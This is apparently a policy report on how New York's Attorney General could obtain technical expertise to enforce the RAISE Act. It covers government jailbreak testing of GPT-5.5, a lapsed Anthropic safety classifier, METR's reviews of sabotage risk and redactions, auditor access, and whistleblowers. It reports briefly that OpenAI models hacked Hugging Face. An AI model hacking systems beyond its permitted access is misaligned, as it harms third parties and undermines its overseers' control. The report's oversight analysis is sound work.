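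OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testing confirmed the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test that version, so although it had the expertise to find a serious flaw in six hours, it could not confirm the repair.

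Checking records can sometimes reveal a failed safeguard without any testing. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguard classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content. As ai.rud.is pointed out, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The company raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Depending on the cause, a log of when the classifier ran and what it covered might have been enough to find the gap.

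The public learned of the gap because Anthropic chose to disclose it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the 186-page document in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to reveal. A less open developer might have fixed the classifier without saying so, and an outsider testing the model afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

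### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed recent example of what specialists can learn inside a developer. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Though separate from weapons or cyberattacks, this matters for safety testing because when a company's models improve faster, it has less time to test each one and its tests go out of date sooner.

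The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free for data analysis. At 40 hours a week, the work came to about 1,100 hours. At the $500 an hour assumed earlier for consultants, the same work would cost the Attorney General about $550,000, more than half the maximum penalty for a first violation of the RAISE Act.

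Anthropic gave METR data on the main stages of training, the computing power it used, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented", as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR checked records and judged methods but did not repeat Anthropic's tests on those models.

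#### What METR estimated

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate.

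The 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure was 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks was distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A reviewer could not choose among these figures without understanding how the index works.

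According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

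#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of redacted material as intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see METR's conclusion about bottlenecks but not the analysis behind it. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

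Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Redactions are not always so important. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

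The internal data also gave METR a better view of the trend. Mowshowitz argued that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that ability had jumped once and then improved at the old rate. Scores for the newer internal models made a lasting acceleration look more likely and raised the estimate from 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

#### Why METR found the August report understated

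In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this to investors. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reported that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

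The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close the company thought it might be to a threshold that mattered under its own policy. This is like a developer with a threshold of 20 files estimating its model's true average at 19.7 and telling the public only that the model was below the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the company reaches its threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

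Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had told investors that week that it might do so imminently. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

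Much of this argument depends on the baseline. METR compared the current rate with Anthropic's average progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledged that an unusually slow period could make the later increase look bigger. Suppose Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI helped much was 1.2 times that average. A current rate of 1.9 times the average would then be about 1.6 times the fastest rate, which is less than double. A lawyer could read the threshold in Anthropic's policy but would need help arguing which baseline was right.

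### Levels of access for outside reviewers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of access to an AI model. With black-box access, a reviewer can only send the model requests and read its replies. White-box access includes the weights and internal workings, so the reviewer can fine-tune the model or mount stronger attacks on its safeguards. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as its documentation, training data and internal test results.

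The Attorney General's office could get black-box access to a released model by buying an account. A subpoena would mainly provide outside-the-box access. White-box access would be much harder to get, because the developer would fight to keep its weights secret and the office would have to store them securely.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards with four "AI assurance levels", which run from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand a developer's attempts to deceive the auditor. METR's work at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks and relied on data the company agreed to share, so it falls well short of the highest level. METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it saw both redacted and unredacted drafts.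 It acknowledged then that its practices would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

METR's access has varied a lot, even between reviews of the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, METR (2026) saw five passages that were left out of the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

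The table gives the resources that reviewers and researchers reported for different kinds of work.

| Work | Who did it | Reported access, time or computing |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a method from one internal document | Jurkovic and colleagues | Anthropic's internal risk report; a light review |
| Judging a method from documents and answers | METR, on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions |
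| Judging company results and running a few tests | METR, on Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, one interview, ten business days with the model |
| Checking internal data and judging a method | METR, on research at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks, about 15 interviews |
| Testing a safeguard | UK AI Security Institute, on GPT-5.5 | Six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak |
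| Improving a model's score | Wei and colleagues | Eight hours of computing on one type of AI chip |

Repeating part of a test can evidently take less time than a thorough review of records. But the six hours do not include the years it takes to become good at red teaming, and the institute's testers had to find only one flaw. Showing that a model cannot do something takes much longer, because the tester has to try many approaches and may still miss one that works.

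### What records can settle without a new test

An enforcer could arguably do most of its work from records. Staff with the right documents could have found the missing survey answer and perhaps the classifier gap without running a model. They could also have compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and seen, without any knowledge of machine learning, that the private one was less certain. Even METR, which has the skills to test models, relied mainly on records and interviews in its largest assessment of Anthropic.

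Records are also enough to support many claims that a developer broke its own framework. If the office runs a new test, the developer can object that the office tested a later version of the model or used different tools.

Records can mislead a reader who does not understand them, though. In informal polls on Slack, the workplace messaging service, Anthropic staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. A lawyer who found that figure beside a public statement that research was "not yet" twice as fast might think the company had lied, but the first figure measures how fast staff work and the second measures overall progress, which is also limited by the wait for computing power to run experiments. Cotra estimated that researchers might have to work about ten times faster to double the overall rate of progress. METR treated the polls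 as very loose evidence.

Records don't show which tests a developer should have run but didn't, so the reviewer must know enough to ask about them. A developer could also deceive a reviewer by no longer recording unfavorable results.

The Attorney General's office would have some advantages over METR, because it does not depend on a developer's goodwill and could subpoena records that METR could only request. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

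The office would still need someone to interpret the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. The office's lawyers and data scientists would find the same material at least as hard to interpret.

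## What other agencies and evaluators can supply

Several public bodies and non-profits employ people who test frontier models, and the Attorney General's office could ask them for help. Their expertise will be useful in a RAISE Act case only if they can see the relevant evidence and are free to share what they learn. An evaluator that has tested a developer's unreleased model may have agreed to keep the results confidential, and a university researcher may be free to talk but have no access to the developer's records.

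### DIGIT

DIGIT is the office's closest partner because it receives developers' reports and decides which ones to forward. It is also very new. Spangler reported that its first full-time hire is Marc Gilman, the deputy director, whom Hochul introduced on 21 September 2026 and who will oversee the Act's rollout. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school and used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California. That experience suits registering companies and checking their paperwork, but the Attorney General already has plenty of lawyers and is short of people who have tested a model.

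DIGIT opened its registration portal 50 days after Hochul introduced Gilman. Accounts of the launch mention no engineers or model testers on DIGIT's staff. A spokesperson declined to detail how the state would act against developers that fail to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

DIGIT must produce annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the Act, which would be hard to do well with lawyers alone. If it hires technical staff for this work, they could also explain a developer's incident report to the Attorney General's lawyers or suggest what to ask for in a subpoena.

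DIGIT's power to write regulations might help the office even more than DIGIT's staff could. If DIGIT made developers keep complete test logs for several years, which the Act does not require, the office's data scientists would have far more to analyze, at almost no cost to the state. A developer might challenge such a regulation by arguing that the Act's retention rule covers only redacted material.

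#### Whether the levy can pay for the Attorney General's work

The Act gives the state a new source of money for oversight. Under section 1428(4), as published on the New York State Senate website, the department charges large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of "administering the obligations imposed by this article". A developer that doesn't pay cannot lawfully develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and DIGIT can impose a penalty equal to the unpaid amount. The levy should therefore be fairly dependable.

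The Attorney General could argue that the levy also covers enforcement, because the section does not name the agency whose expenses count and includes "all direct and indirect costs". By contrast, section 206 of New York's Financial Services Law, under which the Department of Financial Services charges banks and insurers, refers to the department's own operating expenses. A court could read the RAISE Act's broader wording as deliberate.

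The narrower reading still seems more likely. The department sets and collects the levy, and "administering" a law usually means running a scheme, such as a registration system, rather than suing people who break the rules. The Act covers the Attorney General's lawsuits in a separate section that does not mention the levy. Cybersecurity Law Report described the levy as covering the department's costs. Developers would have a strong incentive to sue if the state billed them for lawsuits against themselves or their rivals.

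The state could avoid the dispute by spending the levy on technical staff at DIGIT. If DIGIT hired four experienced testers at a full cost of $300,000 each and ten developers split the bill equally, each developer would pay $120,000 a year, a trivial amount for a company with revenue above $500 million. The testers' reviews of frameworks and reports would clearly count as administering the Act, and the Attorney General's lawyers could consult the testers. The Attorney General's office might still need its own expert for a trial, particularly if the developer argued that DIGIT's staff had already approved its framework.

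### The research centre at Binghamton

New York is also building a much larger pool of expertise at its universities. Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University, on the day the DIGIT portal opened. FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reported that the centre would bring together more than 80 scientists to evaluate the most advanced models independently. Its research will include AI security, biosecurity and methods for understanding how models work. The Attorney General's office has no expertise in some of these areas.

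The centre has $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and an initial $25 million from the State University of New York (SUNY). It can also use the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project. SUNY said it wanted the centre to be the only public academic centre in the country for basic technical research on AI safety, security and transparency.

The figure of 80 scientists probably overstates how much help is available now. The scientists will stay at their own institutions, where most of them presumably have teaching and other research to do, and the state still plans to recruit nationally. Both co-directors, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, are interim. After Hochul first announced the centre, Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper, reported that the university would look for a temporary site over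 the summer.

The centre already has a role under the RAISE Act. Chip Dispatch reported that it would work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, which is a sensible use of academics because the frameworks are public. A professional model evaluator could tell whether a framework describes its capability thresholds in enough detail to hold the developer to them. The review could also produce leads for the Attorney General, if DIGIT passes them on.

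For a lawsuit, the office could hire the centre's scientists as consultants or expert witnesses, as it does with academics in other fields. Their published work could also help evidence meet the Frye standard. The centre plans to develop tools, measurements and standards for assessing advanced models, and if other laboratories adopted them, a judge would be more likely to admit evidence based on them. That would probably take years, so the first RAISE Act cases are unlikely to benefit.

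The scientists have no legal right to see a developer's unreleased models or internal records. In the hypothetical cyberattack case, they could build 40 new practice networks and give the released model ten tries at each, but they could not find out why the developer had given it only one. Developers commonly forbid hacking in their terms of use, so a company might also block the scientists' account unless it had agreed to the test. The office could fill part of this gap by subpoenaing the records and hiring a scientist from the centre to read them.

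### Federal agencies

The US government has employed model evaluators for longer than New York has. They work at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers have voluntarily given CAISSI access to models, including before release. It would be a natural place for a state to seek a competent second opinion on a dangerous capability evaluation.

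CAISI is in a poor position to help. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year. One review on the scale of METR's at Anthropic would cost about $550,000 at consultants' rates, more than 5 per cent of that budget. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, has been acting director since.

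CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The government later asked CAISSI officials to report informally to the White House, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring more money. New York cannot currently count on seeing what CAISSI learns about a developer's model.

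Some of CAISSI's work still reaches the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark developed in partnership with CAISSI to help government agencies judge the risk from AI in chemistry. The Attorney General's office could compare a developer's own test with the benchmark, but it would still need a chemist to explain whether a high score means that a model could help someone make a weapon.

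The Federal Trade Commission is a different kind of partner because it enforces the law. It set up an Office of Technology in 2023 so that technologists could work on cases alongside its lawyers, much as the ASSET Unit is supposed to do in New York. Federal law lets the commission share material from its investigations with state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential and use it only for official purposes. The commission and the New York attorney general's office have already worked together on children's privacy. The commission cannot enforce the RAISE Act, but if it investigated a developer for deceiving customers about safety, the same test records could be relevant to a state case under the act.

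CAISSI has no duty to help a state prosecutor, and a state subpoena generally cannot force a federal agency to hand over its records. The office could ask the developer for whatever it sent to CAISSI, which would be quicker than trying to get the records from the federal government. It could get CAISSI's own analysis that way only if the developer had received a copy.

#### The effort to override state AI laws

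Federal help also depends on politics. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also created an AI Litigation Task Force to bring such challenges. In September a White House official told Newsday that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation.

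An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court, or Congress would have to override the states. But an agency that answers to the president has little reason to lend its experts to a state enforcing a law he objects to. The Federal Trade Commission is in an especially awkward position because Trump's order asked it to explain when federal law overrides state rules that make AI models alter truthful answers. The RAISE Act has no such rule, so the conflict is indirect, but it could still make the commission cautious.

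Congress might strengthen federal testing and weaken New York's law in the same bill. In June a House committee approved a measure to establish the federal centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its present budget. A coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject that draft because it would also pre-empt state AI laws, according to Fox-Sowell. James earlier joined attorneys general from both parties in opposing federal limits on the states.

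The more recent bills are more favourable to New York. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI without overriding stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations to check models. Any of these could produce the expert evidence the Attorney General needs, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, so the office should expect to handle its first cases without them.

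If the task force persuaded a court to suspend the RAISE Act, the levy would presumably stop too, since it is part of the same Act. The Attorney General could still use the state's general consumer laws to sue a developer for deceiving New Yorkers, but would need just as much technical help and have less money to pay for it.

### The UK and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute, which found the jailbreak in GPT-5.5, may be the strongest government evaluator. The Associated Press put the US centre's funding at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million a year. The institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, far ahead of anything New York could build soon.

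No British law requires developers to give the institute their models. The institute depends on their cooperation, which it could lose if its staff regularly testified against them in American courts. New York also has no practical way to compel a foreign government to share unpublished results. But the office can use what the institute publishes, including specific findings about a safeguard that a developer claims is working. It can also use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. One of the office's data scientists could learn it without anyone's permission, though a beginner would need guidance on which tests to run.

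The European Union has more legal power. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy specialists as well as technical people. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and require access to a model so that it or independent experts can evaluate it. The Attorney General's office could probably get many of the same documents with a subpoena, but it has no comparable power to make a developer give testers access to its model.

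EU law lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators only if they have a confidentiality arrangement, and it isn't clear that a single American state could get one. The developers are an easier source. Those that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to send the AI Office a report on the risks and testing of each new model. New York could subpoena a developer's copy of that report, which is probably fuller than the summary the RAISE Act requires the developer to publish. A lawyer could spot any differences between the two.

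### Other states

California is the most useful ally among the states because it already has a case against OpenAI and a safety law very similar to New York's. The two states' offices could agree to share documents and expert advice, within the limits of California law and any court orders. If California, New York and one other state split a $550,000 review evenly, each would pay about $183,000.

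California is also trying to make such reviews routine. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system of independent safety audits for AI models. In November a report he had commissioned proposed independent monitors at AI labs and state power to order emergency shutdowns. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the proposals from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California could therefore get better technical evidence than New York about the same companies, but its legislature would have to act first.

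Chip Dispatch reported that Illinois's safety law, Senate Bill 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and has similar requirements to New York's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. New York's law does not require audits, but large developers that operate in both states will have to commission them for Illinois. The Attorney General could subpoena an audit report from a developer as soon as it exists. Lawyers with no machine learning experience would then have a specialist's view of whether the developer followed its framework, although an audit under Illinois law would not necessarily cover every promise that matters in New York.

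The states could also share reports directly. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed a secure channel on a platform that state financial regulators already use for licensing. DIGIT is well placed to use such a channel because it belongs to the Department of Financial Services. Narayan was concerned that some of the most serious risks appear while developers are still using models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than in their public products.

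The proposal would help other states more than New York at first. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, so New York will usually hear first. New York would gain more if other states sent back their analysis of a report, or if several of them noticed similar incidents at the same company. A shared platform would not supply the people to do that analysis.

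Most states have few technical experts. In a survey of state technology officers, 75 per cent called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The survey also found that at least 46 states had chosen someone to direct their AI projects, according to Fox-Sowell, but many of those officials lacked the staff, money and authority for the job. Even a coalition of forty attorneys general probably wouldn't have many experts of its own.

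Attorneys general have also tried to learn about AI together. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* describes a bipartisan group under Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah. The group brings in experts, develops basic safeguards for the industry and gives its members a forum to coordinate. Its partners include OpenAI and Microsoft, which know a lot about how developers test their models. These companies could reasonably brief the office on how AI works, but it could hardly rely on OpenAI's advice about a case against OpenAI or a close competitor.

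The table compares the public bodies that might help.

| Body | Staff and funding | Access to models or records | Sharing with the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | A lawyer as deputy director; a levy on developers | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Allowed, at its discretion |
| Binghamton centre | More than 80 scientists at several institutions; at least $55 million | Released models; records only if someone provides them | Can publish findings or advise on a case |
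| CAISSI | $10 million a year; an acting director | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Voluntary, and unlikely during a dispute over state laws |
| Federal Trade Commission | Technologists working with its lawyers | Company records, through legal demands | Allowed if the state keeps them confidential |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Published findings; anything else is voluntary |
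| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand documents and access to models | Requires a confidentiality arrangement |
| California Attorney General | Lawyers already suing OpenAI | OpenAI's records, through a subpoena | Possible by agreement |

### Private evaluators and auditors

Much of the best expertise is outside government. METR's assessment of Anthropic required skills that no state agency in New York has yet advertised for, and some companies test models for developers commercially. The Attorney General could hire outside experts, but some of them will have signed confidentiality agreements with the developer under investigation. Companies would also be less willing to give access to an evaluator that regularly told prosecutors what it had seen there. The office would usually do better to get the records from the developer and pay an evaluator who had not worked on that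 model to interpret them.

Developers will soon hire more evaluators themselves. In September, Trump and six companies agreed on a self-regulation plan that included independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They are due to have external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, the day before the RAISE Act takes effect. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

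These audits could give the Attorney General substantial evidence. The office would often learn from a transparency report that a developer had used an auditor, and could then subpoena the findings. An auditor's private warning that a test was too weak would be strong evidence if the developer had then published a reassuring summary. But the plan is voluntary, and the companies might ask for narrow audits or receive the most awkward findings by phone rather than in writing.

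The companies also choose and pay the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest that assessors have in data breach settlements. An investigator who relied on an audit report could adopt its bias without noticing. Audits of company accounts have the same problem, which is why US law bars accounting firms from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. The RAISE Act has no equivalent rule for AI auditors.

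Evaluators face pressures besides money. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that many AI safety groups had privately agreed with a November statement criticising Anthropic but felt unable to sign it without risking relationships or future funding. Hendrycks signed the statement and did not name the groups, so his account is weak evidence of how common this is. It is consistent, though, with METR's acknowledgement that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's access. Ownership can matter too. In 2025 Meta bought almost half of Scale, which published the federal chemistry benchmark, and that benchmark could be used to judge Meta's models.

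Evaluators with close ties to developers still publish findings that developers dislike, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to check an evaluator's work, and perhaps repeat part of it, but not a reason to ignore every evaluator who has one.

Conflicts of interest are easier to check for if the state controls the payment. DIGIT could pay testers on its staff from the levy, so no developer could pick them or withhold their fees. In a single case, the office could ask a prospective expert to disclose all past work for the developer and its main rivals, and have a second expert from a different organisation review the analysis. The developer's lawyers would ask about those ties at trial anyway. An expert with no connection to any AI company would be easier to defend but might never have seen how a developer runs its tests, so the office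 will probably have to accept some past connections and disclose them early.

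## What employees of AI companies can report

The staff who tested a developer's model know the most about how it was tested. Outside evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them, and a subpoena covers only the records a lawyer thinks to request. An employee may already know which test run the developer left out of its report. The law article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that trade secrecy hides so much about AI in general that whistleblowing may be an appropriate way to bring it to light.

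### The September 2026 alert

In September 2026 the Attorney General's office published an alert urging workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through its online whistleblower portal. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the portal is open to any worker with relevant inside knowledge and to other people with information about possible violations. They can report confidentially or anonymously. The office asked for reports about companies' conduct in developing AI products, which is a much broader subject than the catastrophic risks in the RAISE Act. The alert named no company or investigation. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) described the state as "actively soliciting" complaints.

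The alert named three laws: the RAISE Act, which the office said it had helped to draft; New York's SHIELD Act, which requires companies to take reasonable care of people's private information; and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The office may have mentioned the hacking law because OpenAI had disclosed about two months earlier that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

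The RAISE Act was not yet in force in September, so a tip that month about a weak safety test could not have led to a penalty under it. The SHIELD Act would not have helped either, because it protects personal data, not the quality of a company's testing. The office could still have used the tip to prepare for January, or to build a consumer law case if the company had misled its customers.

The New York Attorney General's whistleblower portal is not specific to AI. Users download Tor, a browser that hides where its traffic comes from, then open the portal and fill in a form, according to Constantine Cannon's *New York Poised to Become One of Most Whistleblower-Friendly Places*. They can also upload files, and each user gets a unique code for further messages with the office, according to *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"*. The code matters a lot in a technical case because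 it lets an investigator ask an anonymous source what a log entry means.

### What an employee can prove

Employees are particularly useful for showing that something did not happen. Test logs record the tests a developer ran, but an investigator reading them may not notice that a promised test is missing. An employee can explain that the developer skipped it to meet a launch date. If the developer's framework clearly promised the test, a lawyer can then use the logs and the release date to show that the developer broke its promise.

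An employee can also report when a threshold changed. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical cyberattack test had set its threshold at 15 files, then raised it to 20 after an early run retrieved 17. The published framework would show only the final number. An employee who was in the meeting where it changed could describe the order of events and tell the office which draft to ask for. It would be harder to decide whether the change was dishonest, because the testers may have had a good reason for it, such as finding that several of the practice networks were much easier to break into than real ones. An evaluation specialist would have to examine the networks to check.

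The most valuable tip might be about a test result that the developer left out. The employee can show that the test was run, who saw the score and who decided not to report it. This evidence bears directly on the Act's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. But a developer can have good reasons to leave out a result, such as a software fault, and someone who only heard about the score may not know them.

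An employee who tests models could privately teach the office how testing is done, and could testify in court about events they saw. The office would do better to get an opinion that the testing was inadequate from an independent expert, because the developer's lawyers would point out that the employee was in a dispute with the company.

### From a tip to a complaint

Suppose an engineer uses the portal in March 2027. According to the developer's transparency report, the model retrieved 4 of 40 files with one try at each network. The engineer writes that the team also ran the test with ten tries at each network, that the model retrieved 26 files, and that a manager called the run "exploratory" and kept it out of the report. In its framework, the developer promises safeguards for any model that retrieves 20 files "in realistic testing".

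A lawyer unfamiliar with elicitation might mistake this for a quarrel about method and put it aside, so one of the office's data scientists should probably see such tips early. The lawyer would then use the engineer's code to ask whether the engineer saw the score firsthand, which version of the model the team tested, and who else knew. The lawyer should also tell the engineer not to send the company's confidential legal advice, because it could cause trouble for the case later.

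The office would then subpoena the developer. It should ask for every run of the cyberattack test over several months, because if it asked only for the ten-try run, the company would know that someone had talked to the office. It should move quickly, since the RAISE Act would not stop the developer from deleting most of its logs.

When the records arrive, a data scientist can confirm the score of 26. An outside expert then reads the transcripts and finds that in some cases the model didn't break into anything, because a tester had left a copy of the hidden file in an open folder. Five such cases would lower the score to 21, which still passes the threshold, but seven would lower it to 19, and the engineer would have been honest but mistaken. The expert would also have to judge whether ten tries was "realistic", a term the framework does not define.

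A score of 21 would let the office accuse the developer of failing to follow its framework and of publishing a misleading summary. The complaint would cite the company's own logs and messages, so the engineer might not have to testify or even give a name. The tip would have saved months of searching, but the expert would still have had to do almost all the same work.

### Theranos and Cambridge Analytica

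Theranos, a California company that claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood, is a close parallel because the dispute was about the quality of tests. In 2014 an employee, Tyler Shultz, wrote to New York's health department under a false name to ask about the company's handling of proficiency tests, which check whether a laboratory gets the right answer on samples from an outside body. An official told him that what he described would be a form of cheating. The department could interpret an anonymous question straight away because it employed people who understood laboratories.

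Federal regulators took the decisive action. Erika Cheung, who had worked in the company's laboratory, wrote to the agency that oversees US laboratories in September 2015. Its inspectors visited that autumn, reviewed the quality-control records and found problems that they said put patients in immediate jeopardy. In July 2016 the agency announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate. Cheung had told the inspectors where to look, but they also knew how to recognise bad quality control and had published standards to measure it against.

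An insider can be right about the facts but less reliable about what a technology can do, as the Cambridge Analytica case shows. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy, gave journalists documents showing that it had paid for data harvested from millions of Facebook users. He called the tool he had helped build a "psychological warfare" tool. Within a week of the first reports in March 2018, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, searched the company's premises under a warrant.

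The regulator was already investigating political uses of data, and it went on to examine 700 terabytes of material. It fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018, the most the law then allowed. By 2020 it had concluded that Cambridge Analytica's methods mostly used commonly available technology, and that some of the company's own staff had doubted their accuracy. Wylie's documents were good evidence of where the data came from, but the regulator needed two more years to work out how powerful the tool was.

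The Attorney General's office could sift through a large volume of data, as the British investigators did, but it would probably need outside help to recognise a bad safety test as easily as the laboratory inspectors recognised bad quality control.

### What protects an employee in New York

The RAISE Act itself does not protect employees. None of the ten sections of Article 44-B, as listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), is about staff, and the full text of the amendment, published by the Senate, contains no ban on retaliation and no reward for tips. An earlier version of the bill did include employee protections, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. A developer could still promise in its framework that staff can raise safety concerns without punishment.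 Breaking that promise would arguably be a failure to follow the framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

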